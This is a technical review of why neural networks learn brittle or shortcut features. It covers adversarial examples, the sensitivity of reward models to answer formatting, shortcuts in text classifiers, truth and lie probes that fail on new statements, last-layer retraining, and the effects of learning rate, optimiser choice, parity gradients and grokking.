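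Zhang and colleagues have a different explanation for the turnover. They think fine detail misleads the network only when it aligns with the coarse structure of the same image, and that cropping breaks this alignment in some photographs and creates it in others. To test this, they combined the fine detail of jammed photographs with the coarse structure of photographs that both networks had classified correctly. Only 0.17% of the combinations received the jammed photograph's wrong label. This result fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one in which fine detail is too weak to change the network's answer except in borderline images.

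A second standard network, trained from different starting weights, would help to decide between these explanations. It would also get some photographs right that the first one gets wrong. If there were about as many of these as there are jammed photographs, and filtering restored about as many of them, there would be no reason to attribute the disagreement to non-robust features. *Natural Jammers* has no such control, and it reports no filter result for the photographs that both of its networks got wrong.

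The jammed group depends on the choice of robust network. When the researchers kept the standard network and changed only the perturbation limit used in adversarial training, the two jammed groups shared 40% to 47% of their combined photographs. Across different designs, the overlap was typically below 15%. Useful features therefore likely mislead standard networks on some ordinary photographs, but many of the disagreements counted in the 4.28% figure probably have other causes.

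### Reward models and the format of an answer

In text, a brittle feature can be a word, a phrase or a layout. Such features matter especially for reward models, which developers train to score a language model's answers and then use to steer that model towards high-scoring ones. Tests of reward models consist of pairs of answers, one better than the other, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

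Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, took RewardBench, a standard test of this kind, and altered its questions and answers in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. In the test's mathematics problems, the correct solution always gives the final answer in a box, and the wrong solution always gives it under a heading. One of the alterations swapped these formats, which could lower accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

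The models used the format as a shortcut, but they must also have used the mathematics, since accuracy stayed well above 50%. The swap makes the format point to the wrong solution, so it probably lowered accuracy more than removing the format cue would have. The score without the swap is not quite a same-distribution result, because RewardBench is not a sample of the models' training data.

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models of their own, which allows a cleaner comparison. A standard one learned to predict people's ratings of answers. Another had the same task plus a penalty,

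(score of the answer − score of its paraphrase)²,

which discourages it from relying on wording. The table gives their accuracy on the original pairs and on the altered ones, averaged over the alterations that apply to each category.

| Category | Standard, original | Standard, altered | With penalty, original | With penalty, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
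| Chat, hard cases | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On hard chat cases, the standard model was only four points above guessing after the alterations. The penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs and raised it on the altered ones, much as adversarial training did for most of the medical images. The exception was safety, where accuracy fell on both, perhaps because the training data contained no examples specifically about safety. The penalty used only paraphrases, but it also reduced the damage from very different alterations, such as typos and irrelevant text. In chat, the average drop from alterations other than paraphrasing fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points.

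Wu and colleagues' alterations weren't tailored to any particular reward model, so they don't test for non-robust features in the strict sense. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to such a test. One of its methods uses the reward model's gradients to find the most influential words in two answers, has a language model replace them with synonyms, and repeats this until the preference flips. The paper attributes the flips to "unstable" features, which it likens to the useful but non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues.

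Its definition leaves out half of that idea, because it doesn't require a feature to help predict anyone's preference. A feature counts as unstable if the difference in its value between the two answers changes enough when they are reworded. Such a feature could be inactive on ordinary answers and respond only to odd wording, which would make it resemble the useless part of Ilyas and colleagues' mixed features.

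It is unclear whether better reward models avoid these problems. Wu and colleagues found similar drops in small and large models, and the classifier that scored best on the original test lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations. But *R-Align* (2026) found that more capable reward models chose the right answer for the wrong reason less often. These results could both be true, because a model can give sound reasons for its choices and still be sensitive to formatting. *R-Align* also found that the models differed little in plain accuracy, with most scoring around 90% on a newer version of RewardBench. A good score on a familiar test is therefore weak evidence of which features a reward model uses.

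### Surface patterns in text classifiers

A trained network may not use a pattern that predicts the label in a data set. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) therefore treats whether a pattern predicts the label and whether the network uses it as separate questions. Its main example is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86). If a third of the pairs without the word are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are.

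Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text contains the pattern.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label, and a repeat of the test on separate examples removes those that fail to replicate.
3. A screening step looks at examples that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one it suggests. It keeps the pattern if the classifier predicts the suggested label more often on these examples than on those without the pattern.
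4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. If the classifier then becomes less confident in the suggested label, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that it was using the pattern.

Sample-specific patterns would rarely pass the repeat in the second step, so the patterns that remain are shortcuts.

Researchers train the language networks BERT and RoBERTa on large amounts of text and then adapt them to a task, here with the same sentence pairs. Of ten patterns tested on each network, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. RoBERTa didn't use patterns associated with contradiction that BERT relied on, so the data alone don't determine which shortcuts a network learns. Differences in earlier training may also matter, as they did for networks that learned from images with planted perturbations.

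When networks classified film reviews and similar texts as positive or negative, the method found patterns associated with the labels but none that the networks used. A search for correlations would have wrongly flagged those patterns.

The MNLI shortcuts do affect accuracy on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading clue to whether one sentence follows from the other. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to rebalance the data and retrained only the last layer, accuracy on HANS rose by up to 12.58 percentage points. This gain depends on the retraining method as well as on the shortcuts, so it does not measure how much the shortcuts had lowered accuracy.

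### Probes that reverse on new statements

Researchers also train small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of a language model, for example to tell whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying. Probes often score almost perfectly on held-out examples from the same source as their training data, but much worse on other topics or phrasings. Four papers report such drops: *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). The table gives the AUROC for one result from each, in that order.

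| Probe trained on | Tested on | Same source | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of lie | Other types of lie | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Lies in a setting that inverts expectations | Five types of true and false statements | above 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Answers to TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions | HaluEval, a test for made-up content | above 0.87 | 0.18–0.33 |
| Plain statements | The same kind of statement, negated | almost 1 | about 0 |

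The third row applies to models with at least a billion weights, most but not all of which had low scores. The last row applies to layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, the probe also worked on negated statements.

An AUROC far below 0.5 means the probe still ranks statements by something related to their truth, but in the wrong order. Negation suggests how this can happen. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, yet both contain the same closely associated words. A probe that measures how well the words go together would be right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one, so this shortcut would reverse completely on the new source. On a validation set with equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the probe's accuracy would be exactly 50%, the same as if the activations held no information about truth.

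*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on interpreting probe scores, provides some support for this kind of explanation. It trains simple classifiers on only the wording of statements, without the activations. On most collections of true and false statements, these classifiers score close to chance. But one trained on "x is larger than y" statements got 0% accuracy on "x is smaller than y" statements. A rule such as "true if the first number is large" would produce this result.

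Probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 scored 7% on the same test with Llama-2-13B and 55% with the larger Llama-2-70B. The 7% is so close to the result for wording that the smaller model's probe had probably learned much the same rule. The larger model's probe did about as well as guessing, but it did not get most answers backwards.

Probes could also do poorly on new sources because they learn sample-specific patterns, since activations have thousands of dimensions and training examples are often few. Varying the amount of training data helps to distinguish the two causes. More examples make sample-specific patterns less harmful, so they should improve scores on both old and new sources. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, more data improved the lie probes on their own type of lie but made them slightly worse on other types, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, with the decline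 starting after about 560 examples. Shortcuts that take more data to learn, such as traces of an instruction to lie in the prompt, would produce this result. It also agrees with Marty and colleagues' theory, in which a larger training set can lead a network to learn a feature that fails elsewhere.

The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026) are trained to detect statements in a text that the source material doesn't support. With a default penalty on large weights, their AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 lower on test examples than on training examples. Keeping only the 512 main directions of variation in the activations reduced this gap to between 0.009 and 0.013, and choosing a better penalty also closed most of it. Much of the original gap was therefore due to patterns specific to the training examples, even though the test examples came from the same source.

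The probes then did better on some tasks than others in a different collection. Their AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on answers to questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, all well above chance. The scores on dialogue were probably lower because the training data contained no dialogue. The training data did contain summaries, but the AUROC on summaries was still 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on those from the original source, so training on the right task was not enough to prevent a drop. On answers to questions, the AUROC was higher than on the original source for three of the four language models whose activations the probes used.

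A model may have a general representation of truth even if a probe fails on new statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained one probe on all its types of statement together, and the probe did well on every type. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) trained a new probe for each altered version of its statements, so a drop in the score indicates that the activations changed, and not merely that a probe learned the wrong rule.

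One study tested ten language models on statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation into French or Spanish. On simple statements in their original wording, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The scores fell as the text became more surprising to the model, and translation lowered them even though it did not make the text measurably more surprising. The scores fell just as steeply on questions that the model normally answered correctly. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest decline with one type of probe, but larger models did slightly better on another measure, based on the models' own true-or-false answers.

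Negation had almost no effect on the retrained non-linear probe. The activations therefore still contained the information needed to judge negated statements, and the reversal in the table is a failure of the original probe. Typos and translations make even a new probe worse at separating true statements from false ones, so training the original probe on different statements would not fully solve the problem.

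## Whether the useful features are missing or merely unused

When a network fails on shifted validation data, the information it needed may be missing or merely unused, as it may be when a probe fails on new statements. The network may never have learned the intended feature, or it may have learned the feature but give it too little weight compared with a shortcut. In the second case, a few hundred new examples may be enough to repair the network.

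### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of most classifiers is linear. If φ(x) is the list of numbers that the last hidden layer computes from an input x, the output is

N(x) = w · φ(x),

where w holds the weights of the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this structure for a test:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on data with a shortcut.
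2. Freeze everything except the last layer, so that φ can't change.
3. Collect a small set of examples in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. The shortcut then says nothing about the label.
4. Discard w, fit a new one on this set, and measure accuracy again.

If accuracy rises to about the level of a network trained without the shortcut, φ already contained the intended feature. If accuracy stays low, φ either lacks the feature or encodes it in a form that a linear layer can't use.

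### Birds on the wrong background

Their main example is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made in 2019 by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%), the background matches the bird. The other 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and a network is usually scored by its accuracy on its worst group.

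Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds, then retrained its last layer on about 500 balanced images. The table also gives their results for CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments, where the shortcuts are, respectively, gender, words such as "never", and mentions of demographic groups.

| Data | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
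|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they estimate accuracy on validation data from the same distribution. Retraining lowered this average for every network. Someone using such data to choose between the two Waterbirds networks would pick the one that misclassifies a quarter of its worst group.

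The Waterbirds network recognised the birds well even before retraining. In a similar run, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. A network trained without any mismatched images scored 38.4% on the ordinary images but 94% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's output for a full image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird contributes 2 towards the correct label and the background contributes 3 towards the label it usually appears with. The output then favours the correct label by 5 when those labels match and by 2 on a grey background, but favours the wrong label by 1 when the labels differ. Halving the weight on the background would correct this error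 without changing the bird features.

The quality of the features also varied much less than the network's own accuracy. With stronger weight decay, the Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy was only 24.1%, but a new last layer raised it to 88.0%.

### Where the features came from

The network could not have learned to recognise birds from the small balanced set, because a network trained on that set from scratch reached only 35.6% on the worst group. But the features needn't have come from the Waterbirds training images either. A ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet, with a new last layer fitted on the balanced set, scored 88.7%. Most of what the test recovered on Waterbirds was therefore available before the network was trained on images containing the shortcut.

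Without pre-training, the Waterbirds network had 6.9% accuracy on its worst group, and retraining the last layer raised this only to 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to a training set too small to teach a network good features from scratch. On CelebA, retraining the last layer raised the worst-group accuracy of a network without pre-training from 39.8% to 85.0%, so that network had learned the intended feature even though its training data contained the shortcut.

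The new last layer also works better when it is trained on examples that the rest of the network has not seen. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7% when Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the training images, and 89.0% when they withheld the rare group (blond men) from the main training and used it only for the last layer. A likely reason is that the network had partly memorised the blond men in its training set, so its features for them differed from its features for new blond men.

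Fewer useful features can be recovered from a network when the shortcut is stronger. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on coloured digits, with five classes and five colours, and varied how often the colour matched the class.

| Colour matches class | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
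| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained on digits with random colours scored 94.5%. We can therefore infer little about the features from a worst-group accuracy of zero. It is hard to know how much of the 77.3% came from training, though, because even random weights may provide usable features for images this simple.

They checked this on images that join a digit to a photograph, where Shah and colleagues had found that networks relied only on the digit. They trained one network on digits alone, then fitted a new last layer to classify the photographs. It scored 61.4%, although its other layers had never trained on a photograph. A network trained on joined images whose digit always matched the label did about as well after the same refitting, so it had learned almost nothing about the photographs. When the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training images,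 the refitted network did much better.

### Networks that had failed on clean images

Networks trained on perturbed images provide a harsher test, because their accuracy on clean images can be at or below chance. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, trained a ResNet-18 on each of eleven perturbed versions of CIFAR-10 and saved its weights after every epoch. They then fitted a new last layer to each saved network using 5,000 clean images. As a baseline, they did the same with an untrained ResNet-18, whose random features gave 35.97% accuracy on clean test images. The table shows the best result over all epochs for seven of the versions.

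| Perturbation in the training images | Accuracy after retraining | Gain over random features |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 69.99% | +34.02 |
| One random pattern per class | 66.79% | +30.82 |
| Autoregressive | 58.73% | +22.76 |
| Synthetic patches | 43.31% | +7.34 |
| Error-minimising, made to withstand adversarial training | 41.02% | +5.05 |
| Error-minimising, one per image | 39.56% | +3.59 |
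| Error-minimising, one per class | 34.09% | −1.88 |

The network trained on adversarial perturbations had the best features, although its own accuracy on clean images was below chance. It had learned patterns that also occur in clean images but linked them to the wrong labels, and the new last layer linked them to the right ones.

Error-minimising noise leaves almost no gradient for learning the content of the images, and networks trained on images with this noise learned features little better than random ones. Two networks that both fail on clean images can therefore differ greatly in what they have learned.

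Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also point out that, after retraining, every trained network had a lower test loss than the untrained one, and conclude that all of them had learned something useful. This is weak evidence for the networks near the bottom of the table, because the untrained network's loss was easy to beat. It was 2.379, higher than the 2.303 that results from giving all ten classes equal probability, so the network's probabilities must have been badly overconfident.

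Retraining the last layer isn't the most accurate way to use 5,000 clean images. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, a network trained from scratch on that many reached 82.30%. On CIFAR-10, retraining the last layer is more useful for testing whether the network has already learned useful features than for improving its accuracy. On Waterbirds it did both, with a much smaller balanced set.

### Features that training discards

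Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that ordinary training often discards useful features permanently. In their view, gradient descent, weight decay and early stopping all favour sparse solutions, in which a network keeps just enough features to lower its training loss. Once it has one feature, it tends not to learn another that provides the same information about the training labels, even if a later task would require the second.

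Their theoretical example has two features, φ₁ and φ₂. Positive examples are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative examples are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the two classes, so the best linear classifier misclassifies whichever point is rarest. If the rarest point is (−1, 0), the rule "positive when φ₁ is above 0.5" classifies the other three correctly using only φ₁. A sparse network would therefore drop φ₂.

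Suppose the new task contains only three of the points. Half its examples are at (0, 1), and a quarter are at each of the positive points. A threshold on φ₂ would classify them all correctly. But φ₁ is 0 for the negative examples and either 1 or −1 for the positive ones, so a new last layer whose only input is φ₁ is right at most 75% of the time. More examples of the new task wouldn't help, and neither would more pre-training data, since the original training set already included all these points.

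Small changes to all the weights may not help either. If fine-tuning moves the weights w only slightly from their pre-trained values w₀, then

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + Σ_j (w_j − w₀_j) · ∂f(x; w₀)/∂w_j.

The derivatives depend only on the pre-trained network, so they act as a fixed set of features, and fine-tuning only sets how much of each to add. The argument fails if fine-tuning moves the weights too far from their pre-trained values. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) found that the later layers change substantially during fine-tuning, so Yang's claim is better supported for a retrained last layer than for a fully fine-tuned network.

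Part of the evidence comes from Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. For images that joined a digit to a photograph, with the digit matching the label 99% of the time, Yang and colleagues report an accuracy of 81% after retraining and 90% for a network trained directly on balanced data. When a picture of clothing replaced the photograph, retraining gave 94% and balanced data 97%. Kirichenko and colleagues had called the recovered accuracy almost optimal. That is fair for the clothing, where the gap is 3 percentage points, but for the photographs the gap is 9 points, so nearly half of the errors left after retraining are avoidable.

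More evidence comes from combining networks. Zhang and Bottou had earlier trained four ResNet-50s on ImageNet from different random starts, joined their features into one list, and fitted a new last layer for each task. On iNaturalist, a collection of animal and plant photographs, this gave 46.55% accuracy, compared with 37.34% for a single wider network with about as many weights. On ImageNet, the two were almost equally accurate. Yang and colleagues later kept the total amount of pre-training roughly constant and divided it among several networks. Each row of the table describes one such combination.

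| Networks | Steps for each | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 78.5% | 40.4% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% |

All the networks saw the same images, so any feature that one had and another lacked was present in the data. ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal these differences. But using five networks also gives the last layer five times as many features, and each network trained for less time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from variety alone. Yang and colleagues call their results an early step rather than a comprehensive account.

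Theory supports the idea that strong specialisation on one task can hurt performance on the next. In the most extreme case that *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) analyses, pre-training reduces the network's features to a single direction. With plenty of pre-training data, the loss on a new linear task is then 1 − α², where α measures how closely the two tasks align. If α is 0.6, the loss stays at 0.64 no matter how many examples of the new task the network trains on. *Features are fate* (2024) found that moderate feature learning could avoid cases in which pre-training does more harm than good.

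### What separates the two cases

Whether a network has a useful feature seems to depend mainly on whether learning it still lowered the training loss after the network had learned the shortcut. Learning from the photograph can't lower the loss further if the digit is always right, but it can if the digit is wrong in even 1% of the images. Error-minimising noise leaves almost no loss for other features to reduce. Pre-training on varied images can make up for this, because the network then starts with the useful features. This is probably why the Waterbirds network recognised birds well even when its training set contained no mismatched images.

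Exceptions to a shortcut don't always make a network learn the intended feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar call it a tenuous assumption that networks learn both features and merely weight them badly in the last layer. In their XOR task, a sufficiently reliable shortcut suppresses the growth of the intended feature throughout the hidden layer, so a new last layer would have little of that feature to use. Memorising the exceptions can have the same effect in a real network. Memorisation also casts doubt on Yang and colleagues' assumption that a network with zero training error on a mixture of tasks would have learned every feature.

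The accuracy after retraining the last layer should therefore be compared with two others. Training only the last layer of an untrained network gives the accuracy possible with random features, and training a whole network on plenty of data without the shortcut gives the accuracy attainable with useful ones. For the adversarial perturbations of CIFAR-10, the retrained network reached 70%, compared with 36% for random features and about 95% for ordinary training on clean images. The network had kept some of the useful features and either lost or never learned others.

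### Large learning rates

The learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, affects which features a network learns. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at different learning rates, mostly until the networks classified every training example correctly. They then tested the networks on data in which a shortcut that had predicted the label in training no longer did. Larger rates gave higher accuracy on this data, up to the point where training became unstable. The choice of rate could change accuracy by up to about 50 percentage points.

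The effect depended strongly on the network. On coloured digits, the best rate beat the worst by about 4 points for a fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50. Larger rates also raised worst-group accuracy for a pre-trained transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to how fast the network's outputs grow. Early in training, the network relies on the shortcut, so it classifies most examples correctly but gets the exceptions wrong. Suppose 1 example in 40 is an exception, with a margin of −1, and the rest have a margin of 1. The exceptions then account for about 10% of the total logistic loss. If a large learning rate quickly makes all outputs five times as large, the exceptions' share rises to 95%. They then dominate the next training steps, which weaken the neurons that depend on the shortcut. With a small learning rate, the outputs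 grow slowly enough for the network to memorise the exceptions and keep the shortcut.

As this account predicts, networks did better on the test data if most of their loss had come from exceptions at some point in training. This is only a correlation, however. Fast growth in the outputs also can't be the only way to reduce reliance on shortcuts, because spectral decoupling does so while keeping the outputs small. Puli and colleagues had suggested that large learning rates help by making the margins more equal. Barsbey and colleagues found the reverse on two of their data sets, where the large learning rate widened the gap between the average loss on exceptions and the average loss on other examples.

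In networks trained with large learning rates, individual neurons in the last hidden layer responded more selectively to the intended classes, so these networks had better features as well as better output-layer weights on them.

Accuracy on the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet also rose with the learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that these datasets contain rare, hidden shortcuts that large learning rates help networks avoid. They support this by showing that networks trained at large rates depended less on image backgrounds. This evidence is indirect, because backgrounds can be useful on ordinary test images, and large rates may help for other reasons.

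### Gradient descent and adaptive optimisers

The adaptive optimisers Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move further than they would under plain gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes plain gradient steps on small random batches. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared all three on seven data sets. Accuracy on unaltered test data was similar, but the networks trained with SGD were much more accurate when random noise or adversarial perturbations were added to the test data.

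To find the reason, they split images into components ranging from coarse to fine. Removing more than half of these from the training images, starting with the finest or the faintest, barely changed accuracy on the original test images. They then added noise to one band of components at a time. Noise in the coarsest band hurt all the networks about equally, while noise in finer bands did much more harm to those trained with Adam or RMSProp.

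In a linear model, for example, suppose every input is a multiple of one pattern, which has the value 10 in one pixel and 0.1 in each of 99 others, and the target is proportional to that multiple. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives each pixel a weight proportional to its value in the pattern, so the strong pixel gets 100 times the weight of each other pixel. Ma and colleagues use sign descent as a simplified stand-in for the adaptive methods. It moves every weight by the same amount, taking only the direction from the gradient, so all 100 pixels get equal weight.

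Both solutions fit the data perfectly, but the second weight vector is about five times as long. For linear models that make no errors on clean data, Ma and colleagues show that the expected loss under the worst perturbation of length ε is

(ε²/2) · ‖w‖².

The second solution therefore has about 25 times the loss under attack, and the same loss as the first on new clean data.

They describe the finer components as irrelevant. This is true in their linear model, where those components are zero in every input, so weight placed on them can't be a useful feature. In real images, fine detail may well predict the label but only repeat what coarser detail already provides. The experiments don't show whether Adam makes a network learn more non-robust features in the strict sense or just leaves it sensitive to directions that carry no information. Either way, the choice of optimiser matters little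 for validation data from the same distribution and more for noisy data.

### When training stops

A network's features also change during training. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that an almost linear decision boundary emerges first and more complex ones later. Stopping early can therefore favour robust features when they are the simpler ones, as with Nakkiran's black and white images. But when the shortcut is simpler than the intended feature, stopping early leaves a network that has learned little besides the shortcut. In Li and Li's model, ordinary training learns the non-robust feature before the robust one.

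*Towards Inadequately Pre-trained Models in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that frozen features, used with a new last layer, worked best on new data sets when they came from a network that had not finished pre-training. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' experiments, the best stopping time depended on the perturbation. With one random pattern per class, the network learned useful features in the first epochs, but they lost much of their value as it came to rely on the pattern. With adversarial perturbations, the features kept improving until the end of training, even though the network's accuracy on clean images had fallen below chance. Validation accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to when the features were most useful.

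## How to tell brittle features from a lack of learning signal

Suppose a network gets nearly all its training examples right, but its validation accuracy is close to chance. The labels may be unrelated to the inputs. The network may have memorised noise although the inputs contain a signal, or learned a shortcut that fails in the validation source. Or the labels may follow a rule that the gradient carries almost no information about, so the network could only memorise its examples. High training accuracy doesn't distinguish these causes, because a large network can fit even random labels. The table shows what to expect from other measurements under each cause.

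| Cause | New examples, same source | New examples, new source | With more training data | What can still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without information | Chance | Chance | No change | Nothing |
| Memorised noise | Near chance | Near chance | Accuracy rises in both | More data, less memorisation |
| Shortcut broken by a shift | High | Near or below chance | Same source stays high, new source may not improve | Training without the shortcut |
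| No usable gradient | Chance | Chance | No change at practical sizes | A learner suited to the rule |

Non-robust features in the strict sense predict the labels of new data from the same source, so the table has no separate row for them. They matter here only if they are also shortcuts.

### Why the gradient hardly depends on a parity rule

In the parity problem, the gradient is almost the same for every hidden subset of the d positions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this as follows. Let h(x) be the correct label, +1 or −1, p(x) the network's output, and g(x) the list of derivatives of p(x) with respect to the weights. For the squared loss ½(p(x) − h(x))², the gradient averaged over all inputs is

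E[ p(x) · g(x) ] − E[ h(x) · g(x) ].

The first term is the same for every rule. For a single weight j, the second term is E[ h(x) · g_j(x) ], which measures how closely the derivative for that weight follows the correct labels.

Any two parity rules are uncorrelated. Multiplying their labels gives the parity of the positions that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, which is even as often as odd over random inputs. Uncorrelated functions with an average square of 1 behave like perpendicular axes, and g_j behaves like an arrow. The squared lengths of the arrow's shadows on the axes add up to at most its own squared length, a fact known as Bessel's inequality:

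Σ_h E[ h(x) · g_j(x) ]² ≤ E[ g_j(x)² ].

The sum has 2^d terms, one for each rule, so the average term is at most E[ g_j(x)² ]/2^d. Adding up the weights gives

average over h of ‖E[ h(x) · g(x) ]‖² ≤ G²/2^d, where G² = E[ ‖g(x)‖² ].

The left-hand side is the mean squared distance of the gradient from the fixed vector E[ p(x) · g(x) ]. The variance of the gradient across rules can't be larger than this, because the mean squared distance is smallest when measured from the mean.

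For d = 30 there are 1,073,741,824 rules, so the part of the gradient that depends on the rule typically has a length of at most about G/32,768. Estimating the gradient from N examples adds a random error of about G/√N, which would exceed the rule-dependent part unless each step used about a billion examples, as many as there are different inputs.

The bound does not quite prove that training must fail. The 2020 paper *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the rule from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report the stronger result that methods that receive each average gradient with a tiny error need exponentially many steps.

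Other learners don't have this difficulty. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and 40 random examples determine which of the 30 positions are in the subset with probability above 99.9%. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for ordinary linear equations, then finds the subset almost instantly.

Additional labels can help too. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each input consisted of k small images of a sloping line, and the label was the parity of the k slopes. Once k was large enough, networks trained only on this label made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that were also trained to predict the slope of each line did much better after 2,500 steps.

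### Chance accuracy before learning

Validation accuracy can also stay at chance for a long stretch of training and then rise. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. The network saw half of the equations, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol, and had to predict the answers to the rest. It fitted nearly all its training equations in under 1,000 steps, but its validation accuracy stayed near chance, about 1%, until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. The researchers called this late generalisation grokking.

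The validation loss rose for most of that time, so anyone who stopped training when it began to rise would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

Grokking takes longer with less data. On the task of combining permutations of five objects, networks given 25% to 30% of the table still reached 99% validation accuracy, but each one-percentage-point reduction in data increased the median time to reach it by 40% to 50%. At that rate, training takes five to eight times as long with 25% of the table as with 30%. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other changes to the training method.

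The network never generalised on one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, within the allotted steps, even when it trained on 95% of the table. The formula determines every answer, but Power and colleagues described the data as "effectively random" for this network. We can't tell from such a run whether more steps would have helped.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. They attribute it to the size of the weights. The training loss is low for all sufficiently large weights, but the test loss is low only for weights of intermediate size. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data long before it generalises. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and other models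 that aren't neural networks. They also induced it by adding input dimensions with spurious information. This presumably works because the extra dimensions give the model more sample-specific patterns to fit.

The delays are much longer on small arithmetic tables than on natural data, so grokking is unlikely to explain why a photo classifier fails. Training for longer with weight decay is still worth trying if the network is small.

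### Sampling error and the source of the examples

The easiest check is whether the accuracy differs from chance. For guesses between two equally common labels on n examples, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.25/n), or 2.5 percentage points for n = 400. An accuracy of 53% is then only 1.2 standard errors above chance, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. But 53% is also compatible with a true accuracy of 57%, which would mean a weak but real signal. Detecting a true accuracy of 53% with 80% probability takes about 2,200 examples.

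An accuracy of 40% on 400 examples is four standard errors below the chance level of 50%, which suggests a feature whose relation to the label has reversed. This calculation assumes that the examples are independent. If they are X-rays of 100 patients, four for each, the standard error could be as large as 5 points instead of 2.5. If 70% of the examples share a label, the chance level is 70%, not 50%.

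The next check is to compare accuracy on validation data from the training source with accuracy on data from elsewhere. If accuracy is high on new examples from the training source and near chance on examples from another source, the network must have learned something from the training source's labels, and the change of source explains the failure. If accuracy is at chance on both, a shortcut can't be the main cause. All of a patient's X-rays have to be on the same side of the split between training and validation data, because a network that recognises patients could otherwise score well without having learned anything about the disease.

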